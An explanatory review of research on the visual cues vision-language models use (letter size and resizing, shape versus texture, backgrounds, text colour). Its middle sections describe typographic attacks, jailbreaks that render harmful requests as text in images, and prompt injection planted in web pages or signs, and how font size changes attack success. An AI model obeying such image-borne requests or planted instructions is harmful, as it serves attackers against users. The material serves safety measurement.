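# Which visual cues vision-language models rely on, and how image rendering affects adversarial prompts

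## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how its cues are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, transcribe receipts, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Researchers also call these models multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). The main commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all accept images.

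Any image contains several visual cues, which are features such as shape, colour or written text that can change a VLM's output. A photograph of a lemon has an outline, a pitted yellow surface, a background and perhaps a price label. A correct answer does not show which of these the model used, so researchers alter one feature and compare the answers. When the image contains writing, they can vary its rendering, meaning how a given string is turned into pixels, including font, size, colour, contrast, background, layout and resolution. Rendering also matters for security, because attackers place misleading labels and forbidden requests inside images, and the look of the writing can affect whether the attack succeeds.

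### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image must also reach the model as vectors. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the standard route as a vision encoder, then a projector, then the language model.

Before a model reads an image, software resizes it, and the rules differ by model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards shrink an image until its long edge is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 visual tokens. For older Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra's default setting keeps nearly every image at full size but rejects one that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the "high" setting would shrink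 that image to 2,500 patches. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) explains that, among open-weight models, Gemma 3 resizes every image to one fixed size, while the Qwen models work at or near the original resolution. A fixed-size model uses the same number of tokens for a thumbnail as for a large scan.

Some VLMs instead cut the image into tiles, often 448 pixels square, and encode each tile separately. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) notes that patches in different tiles cannot exchange information inside the encoder. If a word straddles two tiles, the encoder therefore processes its two parts separately.

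The vision encoder divides the resized image or tile into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. Patches exchange information across the encoder's layers, so each vector also carries information about the patch's surroundings. The projector then converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses, and a merging step usually reduces their number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small two-layer network that does both, compressing each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single visual token. For an image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side and D × D patches merged into each token, the number of visual tokens is H × W / (P² × D²).

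Different models can turn the same image into very different numbers of tokens. The figures below are for an 896-by-896-pixel image in three open-weight model families from 2025. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, and *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token counts for the two Qwen families.

| Model | Patch side | Patches | Visual tokens | Area per token |
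|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14 px | 4,096 | 256 | 56 × 56 px |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 px | 4,096 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 px |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 px | 3,136 | 784 | 32 × 32 px |

Finally, the visual tokens join the text tokens of the user's question, and the language model generates its answer from both, one token at a time. It has no access to the original pixels at this stage. If resizing has erased a detail, the model can only guess it from context unless the application sends a new crop.

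### How many pixels a letter gets

A letter's height in the image a model receives depends on the font size and on how much the image is resized. In a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, capitals in a 14-pixel font are about 10 pixels tall, because font size measures the whole line of type and capitals in common sans-serif fonts take up about seven tenths of it. According to Anthropic's published table, a newer Claude model receives this screenshot at 2,576 by 1,449 pixels and an older one at 1,456 by 819.

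- Newer models: 10 × 2,576 / 3,840 ≈ 6.7 pixels, or 0.24 of the height of a 28-pixel token.
- Older models: 10 × 1,456 / 3,840 ≈ 3.8 pixels, or 0.14 of a token.

In the second case, one visual token covers a square with sides more than seven times the height of a capital letter, so a single vector must represent fragments of several words.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models released by late 2026 on random five-character codes, printed at ten sizes on plain grey canvases of four sizes. It defines the readable size as the capital height at which a model transcribes half the codes exactly. On a canvas small enough not to be shrunk, the readable size for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 was between 4.2 and 4.7 pixels. If the same threshold holds for the screenshot, its text is legible under the newer resizing rule and mostly illegible under the older one, even though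 the font is unchanged.

Vohra and Xu also used the exam to test whether shrinking explains the losses. Sonnet's readable size rose from 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas to 12.0 pixels on an 8,000-by-6,000-pixel canvas. They then ran the Claude models under both resizing rules. On the largest canvas, the newer rule keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so the readable size should be 1.74 times as large under the older rule. The measured ratios were close to that, at 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet.

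For some models, shrinking is only part of the explanation. The readable size of Qwen3.8-27B grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across canvases that its host does not shrink, so a larger surrounding picture seems to do some harm by itself. For Gemini, the number of tokens understates how much detail gets through. The condition of the text also affects how well models read it. Tang and Shin asked volunteers to film packaging, books and other printed objects while walking backwards, then tested 20 commercially served models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the frames in a single pass. Reading began to degrade at a text height of about 20 pixels in this footage, compared with about 5 pixels for clean digital text. A size threshold measured with black print on white therefore does not apply to a photographed sign.

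### Why VLMs read writing at all

The encoder receives written words as patches, like the rest of the image. No part of the pipeline is specific to letters, so the model learns to read through training. Developers want models to read because documents and screens are among the most common images users submit. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists 30 million samples of text in real-world images, about 30 million synthetic samples covering 29 additional languages, and some 7 million documents. Even the first training stage, which updates only the projector and keeps the encoder and language model frozen, includes text-reading data.

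The language model contributes its knowledge of likely words. Tang and Shin note that on a blurred food packet, "Calories" is a good guess for what follows "Nutrition Facts". Such guesses help the user but make it harder to measure how well a model reads, because it may supply words that it could not make out. Random codes, such as those in the eye exam, remove most of the context that makes such guesses possible.

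The ability to read text in images also makes a model vulnerable to attack. Words in a picture and words in the user's message become vectors in the same sequence, and the basic architecture does not mark which are part of the scene and which are instructions. The model has to learn that distinction in training, and the attacks described below exploit cases where it has not.

### The modality gap

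A model can represent a text and a picture of that text quite differently, even though both carry the same content. The separation between the two internal representations is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first described it in CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions and generates no text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and places the output of both on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. For 5,000 photographs and their captions, Liang and colleagues found that the images and captions occupied two separate regions. The distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.82, where 0 would mean that the averages coincide and 2 is the largest distance possible.

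Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text outputs to the networks' state before training. A deep network with random weights squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Training then pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from the others, but the training objective keeps the two cones apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) collects competing explanations, which attribute the gap to insufficient training, the objective itself, or training data in which images and captions carry unequal information. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's results on several tasks by widening the gap, so it is not necessarily a defect.

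Later papers also use "modality gap" for differences in behaviour. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *VISTA-Bench* (2026) use it for the difference in accuracy between a question typed as text and the same question shown as an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) uses it for a difference in attack success, and treats the distance between text and image embeddings as a separate measure. Differences in accuracy and differences in representation need separate names, because a difference in accuracy may come from a difference in representation, but it may also come from poor legibility or shorter reasoning.

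### Cue conflict and ablation

In a cue-conflict test, two cues in one image point to different answers, and the model's answer shows which cue it followed. For example, a picture might combine the outline of a mug with the fuzzy yellow-green surface of a tennis ball, shown with the question "What object is this?" The answer "mug" follows shape, and "tennis ball" follows surface. Suppose that in 100 such pictures a model follows the shape 60 times, follows the surface 25 times, and names something else 15 times. Shape then accounts for 71% of the 85 answers that match either cue, but only 60% of all answers. A paper that reports the first figure without the number of unmatched answers can make the model seem more consistent than it is. The wording of the question also matters, because "What is this made of?" would make surface the right cue to follow.

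An ablation changes or removes one feature and holds the rest fixed. For example, a researcher could draw each of 200 train timetables once in black on white and once in pale grey on white, and ask a model the same question about a departure time for both versions. If accuracy falls from 96% to 81%, the lower contrast caused the 15-point drop, since nothing else changed. Ablation measures how much a feature contributes to performance on questions with one right answer, while cue conflict measures which of two features the model follows when they disagree. A model can do well without colour and still follow colour when it contradicts shape.

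It is hard to change one visual cue without changing others. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied font size on an image of constant dimensions and wrapped the text to fit, so larger letters also took up more lines and filled more of the image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) rendered each question in nine combinations of three fonts and three resolutions, plus one coloured version. In many models, raising the resolution also increases the number of visual tokens, so the test changes two things at once. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every setting, so its token count stayed roughly constant as the resolution changed.

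### Labels, forbidden requests and planted instructions

Three kinds of attack use writing in images, and researchers do not always distinguish them. In a typographic attack, the writing makes the model give a wrong answer about the image. For example, someone props a card reading "pear" against a lemon, and the model reports a pear. Answering breaks no rule, so the model has no reason to refuse.

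A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a typographic jailbreak, the harmful request appears as text inside an image, and the attacker is the person who submits the image to get the answer.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes for that user, such as a web page that an assistant summarises or a sign that a robot's camera passes. Balakrishnan and colleagues call their experiment "typographic prompt injection", and part of their motivation is that agents encounter hostile text on web pages. However, they tested typographic jailbreaks, in which harmful requests are submitted directly as images. Their results may not apply to prompt injection, because a model that reliably refuses to explain a crime may still follow a planted instruction whose content looks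 innocent.

### Attack success rate and its error

The usual score for all three is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. This is easy to count when the aim is a false label, but scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether a free-form reply amounts to harmful compliance. With thousands of replies to score, researchers use a judge model, which is a language model given written scoring criteria.

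Those criteria vary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, had GPT-5 grade each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted grades of 4 and 5 as successes:

ASR = (number of replies with a grade of at least 4) / (number of replies)

Under their rules, a high-level discussion of the topic does not count. Balakrishnan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to give a yes-or-no verdict and told it to count any information that a malicious person could find useful, even when surrounded by warnings. A general explanation with a disclaimer could therefore count under the second set of rules but not the first. This makes ASRs from different papers a poor basis for ranking models. Comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are much safer, but they are still affected by the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as compliance, a model that refuses everything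 scores an ASR of 2%.

Sampling adds a further error that is easier to calculate. For a proportion p measured on n independent prompts, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an ASR of 40% on 50 prompts, the standard error is √(0.24/50) ≈ 0.069 and the interval is 40% ± 13.6 points, or roughly 26% to 54%. On 1,000 prompts, the same ASR gives 40% ± 3.0 points, or 37% to 43%. Using twenty times as many prompts narrows the interval by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A 10-point gap between two fonts is weak evidence of a real difference with 50 prompts per font, although a paired analysis can detect smaller effects when the same prompts are tested in both fonts.

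The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For no successes in 50 attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a better method, runs from 0% to about 7%. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Wang and colleagues tested each model on 16,320 cases, made by combining 272 harmful aims with different framings, images and modes of presentation. Cases that share an aim tend to succeed or fail together, so an interval computed from n = 16,320 would be too narrow for claims about harmful requests in general.

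### Refusal or illegibility

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model read the request and refused it, or that it could not read the request. ASR does not distinguish between the two, which is the main confound in experiments that vary the appearance of an attack. Small type, blur and unusual fonts all make an image harder to read, so any of them could make a model seem safer without making it more likely to refuse requests it can read.

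Balakrishnan and colleagues tested font size by drawing 1,000 harmful requests on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.2% with a 6-pixel font and 21.6% with a 10-pixel font. They infer that models begin to read reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels, but they report no transcription test. The inference is plausible because capitals in a 6-pixel font are only about 4 pixels tall, and lower-case letters are smaller still. Four pixels is at or below the smallest size that most of the newer models could read in the eye exam. But ASR alone cannot show how much of the rise comes from legibility.

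Researchers can tell whether a model declined a request or failed to read it by testing legibility, meaning whether the model can correctly transcribe the writing. They show it the same image, ask only for the text, and count wrong, missing and extra characters against the original. Suppose that two renderings each give an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on 100 prompts. If the model transcribes 95 of the first set correctly, it mostly read the requests and declined them. If it transcribes only 20 of the second set correctly, it failed to read most of the requests, so the 10% is almost no evidence about its safety training.

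van Sprang and colleagues built this check into a test with harmless questions. Each model first transcribed the image, and the main analysis kept only images whose letters and digits it got entirely right. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, correct transcriptions fell from 94.3% at the highest resolution to 57.4% at the lowest. The share of questions that it answered identically in every version was 45.8% over all the questions and 65.7% over those it could read, so poor legibility accounted for a good part of the apparent inconsistency. In jailbreak tests, Wang and colleagues similarly label misread inputs, which made up 4.14% of their image cases and 0.37% of their text cases, and report a conditional success rate that leaves them out.

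A model's own remarks are weaker evidence of what it can read than its transcriptions. In the eye exam, models rarely claimed to have read a code that was far too small for them. But on real photographs, Vohra and Xu found that when a detail was lost, Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. Transcription can also mislead in safety tests, because a model may refuse to copy a harmful request that it can read, and the refusal then looks like a reading failure. Using harmless text of the same length, font and layout avoids this.

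## Shape, texture and background in pictures of objects

Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known cue-conflict test in 2019. It uses pictures of objects, with no writing in them, to test whether image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, recognise objects by their outline or their surface. They separated the two cues with style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another, so a cat can have an elephant's skin.

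*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as 1,280 images selected from the 7,680 possible combinations of 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. The images cover 16 everyday categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. When people named one of the two cues, they chose the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet, the figure was 22%. This suggests that a classifier could do well on ordinary photographs while relying on features that people mostly ignore.

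### Shape bias in VLMs

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the same images to VLMs from 2023 and 2024. They left out 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200. Each model saw a picture with a lettered list of the 16 categories and had to choose the one that best described it. The score is called shape bias:

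shape bias = shape accuracy / (shape accuracy + texture accuracy)

Shape accuracy is the share of all images for which the model names the shape's category, and texture accuracy is the share for which it names the texture's category. InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open-weight model, named the shape in 732 of the 1,200 images (61.0%) and the texture in 340 (28.3%), so its shape bias is 61.0 / (61.0 + 28.3) = 68.3%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Gavrikov and colleagues published.

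| Model | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 732 | 340 | 128 | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 640 | 227 | 333 | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4V | 401 | 436 | 363 | 33.4% | 47.9% |

Of the 19 VLMs that followed the multiple-choice format, 18 had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%. The exception was GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, which had a shape bias of 47.9% and declined to answer about a tenth of the questions. Nearly all the models therefore favoured shape, though much less strongly than people do. When the same models wrote a short description instead, their average shape bias was slightly higher (63.9%, compared with 61.6%), so the multiple-choice format does not explain the preference.

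Much of the preference appears to come from the vision encoder. Many of these VLMs use a version of CLIP built as a vision transformer, the patch-based design described above, and that encoder has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that most VLMs score higher than this, but when they compared 11 VLMs directly with each model's own encoder, the differences averaged almost exactly zero. They ranged from 9.5 points below the encoder to 7.4 points above it, and only four were statistically significant, two in each direction.

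Changing the encoder has a much larger effect. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 21%, so learning from captions does not produce a shape preference by itself. Further training one CLIP vision transformer to classify ImageNet photographs lowered its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%.

The language model still affects individual answers. VLMs and their encoders often made mistakes on different images, even when their overall scores were close. Gavrikov and colleagues also found that three open-weight models gave nearly all the probability to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely options in only 17.7% of cases. These models can therefore answer confidently even when the picture contains a competing cue.

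### Changing the prompt and changing the picture

A user can ask a VLM to attend to one cue. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with a request to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture". Asking for shape usually changed the shape bias little, while asking for texture lowered it more noticeably. They then had a language model write new prompts in a loop, using each prompt's score as feedback for the next.

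With the neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3%. The most effective prompts lowered it to 49% or raised it to 72%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The search for these prompts used the test images, so it shows that such prompts exist, but a prompt written for new pictures may well change shape bias less. People also find it hard to ignore shape. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, volunteers told to ignore it still had a shape bias of about 70%.

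Editing the picture changed shape bias far more than editing the prompt. Cutting the images into small squares and shuffling them reduced InternVL's shape bias to 6.1%, and adding visual noise raised it to 91.7%. That is a range of about 86 points, compared with 23 for prompts. But shuffling destroys the outline and noise destroys the surface pattern, so these edits work by removing one cue, while a prompt leaves both in place. The edits also lower accuracy.

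Gavrikov and colleagues built a second conflict set to check whether steering works for other cues. Each of its 1,200 greyscale images blends the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another. With a neutral prompt, LLaVA-NeXT 7B followed the coarse content in 52.4% of the answers that matched either photograph, and InternVL-Chat 1.1 did so in 34.5%. In the prompt search, each model's highest and lowest shares differed by only about 6 percentage points.

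InternVL has one of the highest shape biases despite its preference for fine detail, possibly because the "shape" in the stylised pictures consists largely of edges, which are fine detail. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers' success at naming the shape in these pictures correlated with their success on edge drawings but not on silhouettes.

### Problems with the shape-bias score

Shape bias leaves out the answers that match neither cue, so models with very different accuracy can get the same score. Kim and colleagues give an extreme example: a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy scores the same as one with 80% and 20%. In the table above, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the highest shape bias of all the VLMs, yet it named the shape in 92 fewer images than InternVL-Chat 1.1. Its score is higher because it named the texture less often.

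As with the legibility problem, a model cannot follow a cue that it cannot recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the stylised images, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well they agreed, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Models may therefore have given some "shape" answers because the texture was too unclear to recognise.

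A short list of options can also make recognition look better than it is. A classifier whose first guess is "rabbit" and second is "cat" may be counted as recognising a cat if "rabbit" is not on the list. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers choose from all their categories, the classifiers named the shape in only 4% of the stylised images and the texture in 21%.

The replacement test has 6,000 pictures that isolate either a shape, such as an hourglass, or a texture, such as brain coral. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct category in the classifier's full list of guesses, so a correct first guess earns 1 and a correct second guess earns ½. A model's sensitivity to shape or texture is its average score on the pictures of that type. Its preference for either one is that sensitivity divided by the sum of both.

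On this test, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.49, which is practically no preference. On the stylised images, the figure was 0.77. The original finding about classifiers therefore depends heavily on how the pictures were made. The preference for shape in VLM encoders is more robust, since all six encoders that Kim and colleagues tested from two large-scale families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape. They did not test complete VLMs. Their pictures also use ten categories for shape and ten others for texture, so the test measures how useful each cue is alone and cannot show which one a model follows when the two conflict.

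### Colour or shape in a new category

The stylised images test categories that a model learned in training. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) instead examines in-context learning, in which a model learns a new category from examples in the prompt, without further training. If every example of a "dax" is a green cube, the word could refer to green things, to cubes or only to green cubes. There is no right answer, so the model's choice shows which feature it generalises.

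Allen and colleagues photographed simple toy blocks and tested Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o with three tasks:

- **One category.** The model saw three objects with the same shape, colour and invented name, and then had to decide whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour.
- **Two categories.** A green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube.
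- **Odd one out.** In a group of three to six objects, one differed from the rest in shape and another in colour, and the model had to choose the one that did not belong.

Each task also had a version that used short descriptions, such as "a red cube", instead of the photographs. The score was the share of shape-based choices minus the share of colour-based choices.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o generalised by shape more than by colour overall. In both naming tasks, all three relied on shape more with photographs than with descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini showed the same pattern, but Claude and GPT-4o relied on shape more with descriptions. Only Claude's reversal was statistically clear.

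When the one-category task used text, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the new name to either kind of object. This gives a score of zero, the same as an even split between shape and colour, which makes the difference between images and text harder to interpret. Part of that difference may reflect a stricter reading of the examples rather than a weaker preference for shape.

Allen and colleagues also compared descriptions that mentioned colour first with descriptions that mentioned shape first, and found that the models gave more weight to whichever came first. Normal English puts colour first, as in "a red cube", which could push the text version towards colour, while a photograph has no such order. Allen and colleagues suggest that models may treat the first feature as more relevant because people tend to write that way, but they did not test this. They describe the work as preliminary,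 and tests of three models on toy blocks are too limited to predict what a current model would do with, say, product photographs.

### Counting the parts of altered objects

Background and memory are harder to separate than shape and texture, because a familiar scene can prompt a model to recall a fact about it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered well-known subjects and asked models to count what was there. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed the number of stars on flags, pieces on chessboards and rows on game boards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

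On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified the subject and gave the usual count every time. On the main set of 1,392 images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual but wrong answer. They did worst on animals and game boards, at just over 2% each. Human volunteers who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

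The 17.05% average covers six counting tasks and a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. The models scored 50.87% on the illusions, about what guessing would give, and averaged 11.4% on the counting tasks. Tripling the width and height of the images raised accuracy by only 2.85 points, so low resolution is not the main cause of the failures. Small details may still have contributed in some tasks, since the models did much worse on car badges than on the larger logos on shoes.

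Vo and colleagues then removed the backgrounds and asked the same questions. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the two published figures.

| Answer | With background | Without background |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.05% | 38.14% |
| Usual answer, but wrong | 75.70% | 35.12% |
| Other wrong answer | 7.25% | 26.74% |

Removing the background cut the share of usual answers by almost 41 points but raised accuracy by only 21. About half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became other mistakes.

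"Background" here also includes the shoe or car that carries a logo. In a related experiment on animals, removing the background meant cropping the picture to its lower half, which removed the animal's head. Both edits remove evidence of what the subject is, as well as the scenery behind it. Vo and colleagues also chose the logo backgrounds to make the task difficult, after noticing that some models could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on plain white. The 21-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much backgrounds matter in ordinary photographs.

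A cleaner test of background keeps the whole object and changes only the scene. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, using ordinary image classifiers, not VLMs. After training on pictures that linked birds to their habitats, a classifier recognised 77% of waterbirds over water but only 13% over land.

### Background, memory or both

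Vo and colleagues ran several other experiments that bear on the role of memory. In one, they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on a strip added to the top of each picture. The name was correct and the original picture was intact, so the strip added no information about the count. Average accuracy still fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. All five models did worse, and o3 and o4-mini lost the most, at about 6.5 points each.

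Naming the subject in the question had a similar effect. Average accuracy for Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini fell from 18.42% to 13.67%, with the largest drop, 17.5 points, on chess pieces. The animal scores did not change, but they were already close to zero. Since a name adds no background to the picture, these losses are evidence that the models were recalling facts about the subject.

To find the source of the error, Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a network's internal vectors contain a given piece of information. The probe used the encoder output of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open-weight VLM, to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. It was right 95.26% of the time, while the complete model nearly always answered "four" and was right 49.71% of the time, about the level of guessing.

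They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it with a remembered fact. The result fits that account, but an image editor added the fifth legs, so the probe could have learned to spot traces of the editing. The complete model was also only 65.52% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there is no fact to remember, while the probe was almost perfect. Some of the failure on animals therefore probably comes from weak counting.

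The surroundings can also mislead a model when it is not relying on memory. Vo and colleagues created new grids for their experiment, so the models could not have memorised them. The number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one altered cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number that the pattern predicted 43.45% of the time and the correct number 22.44% of the time.

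The experiments suggest that background affects answers in two ways. It often matters because it identifies the subject and so prompts the usual answer, but the grids show that the surroundings also have a direct effect. The background-removal test cannot measure how much each contributes, because it changes both at once.

### Altered objects in newer models

Models from 2026 make fewer of these mistakes but still make many. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, mostly with extended reasoning turned off. It used 554 pairs of realistic pictures, made for the study, in which one version has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors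 on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count.

A model could score well on normal pictures without counting carefully. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered versions, below the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. The models gave the usual count about 65% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. Vo and colleagues only added legs to their animals, so their animal test leaves out missing parts, which seem to be the harder case.

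Alzahrani and colleagues also ran a more controlled version of the background test, in which they kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, compared with the 21 points that Vo and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and pictures differ and a blurred animal may still be recognisable from its legs. Even so, the smaller gain suggests that hiding the context fixes only a small part of the problem in realistic pictures.

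Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the losses that Vo and colleagues saw when they added names. The difference may be because a model can already identify a parrot from a clear photograph, whereas a name may add more to a diagram of a chessboard, where Vo and colleagues saw the largest loss.

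Warning the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Extended reasoning added 3.8 points on average in the four open-weight models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried it on. They did not report results with extended reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so the scores for those two may understate what they can do with it.

A closer view of the altered part does not reliably solve the problem either. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested altered objects, logos and brain scans with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and six open-weight models. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The questions drew attention to the usual fact before asking about the picture, which probably lowered these scores. Adding a crop or an enlargement of the relevant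 area helped GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, but it did little for several open-weight models and made some less accurate.

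## Colour and contrast of written words

The colour or contrast of text in an image can change while the words stay the same. A company might print its profits in green and its debts in pale grey, and a VLM summarising the page should ideally give the same summary as for plain black text. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, tested whether such styling changes a model's conclusions. They drew each text on a white canvas of 800 by 600 pixels and changed the colour or greyness of chosen words, keeping the font, line breaks and word positions fixed.

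The tests covered four open-weight models from 2024, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). These were IDEFICS2-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B and two versions of LLaVA-v1.6, one based on the language model Mistral and the other on Vicuna. All four are far smaller than today's leading commercial models, which may respond differently to styling.

### Coloured words in short texts

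The colour test used 100 short texts that mix praise and criticism, such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". The model labelled each text positive, neutral or negative. Ide and colleagues coloured either the positive or the negative words in red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta, at three intensities, and left the rest black. Including the all-black original, each text had 1 + 2 × 6 × 3 = 37 versions.

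A positive label counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The sentiment bias of a colour condition is the change in the average score:

sentiment bias = average score with coloured words − average score with all-black text

Qwen2-VL's bias reached +0.42 when the positive words were green or blue. Across 100 texts, that is a net shift of 42 steps toward positive on the three-label scale. This could mean that 42 texts moved from neutral to positive, or that 21 moved from negative to positive. At least 21 labels changed, and possibly many more, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. The score does not count errors, because a text with both praise and criticism has no single correct label.

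Ide and colleagues summarise each model by its range, the distance between its most positive and most negative bias. Qwen2-VL had the largest range, 0.90, because its bias fell to −0.48 when the negative words were red. The range was 0.52 for IDEFICS2, 0.12 for LLaVA-Vicuna and 0.04 for LLaVA-Mistral. Each range uses only the two most extreme of 36 coloured conditions, so it overstates the typical effect, and a few texts changing label by one step would be enough to produce the smallest range. In Qwen2-VL and IDEFICS2, though, the shifts often had a consistent direction and tended to grow with colour intensity, which is hard to explain by chance.

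It is less clear that these models associate green with approval and red with disapproval. Any colour makes a word stand out from black text, so a model that weighted unusual-looking words more heavily would give higher scores when the positive words are coloured and lower scores when the negative words are, whatever the hue. The two ends of Qwen2-VL's range differ in this way, since one has coloured positive words and the other coloured negative words. A direct test of colour associations would compare the same word, such as "excellent", in green and in red. Ide and colleagues also did not compare the models with human readers, who may well give more weight to coloured words too.

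### Position and colour in long texts

The second set contained 100 longer texts, with all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Ide and colleagues applied the same 37 versions and checked whether each model's label matched the first half or the second.

| Model | Colour range, short texts | Colour range, long texts | Half that the label matched | Share of texts |
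|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | First | 93% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | First | 97% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second | 100% |

Position outweighed colour in most cases. Qwen2-VL had been the model most sensitive to colour on short texts, but here it always gave the label of the second half, whatever the colour. This is little evidence of better reading, because a model that ignores half of a review would be unreliable.

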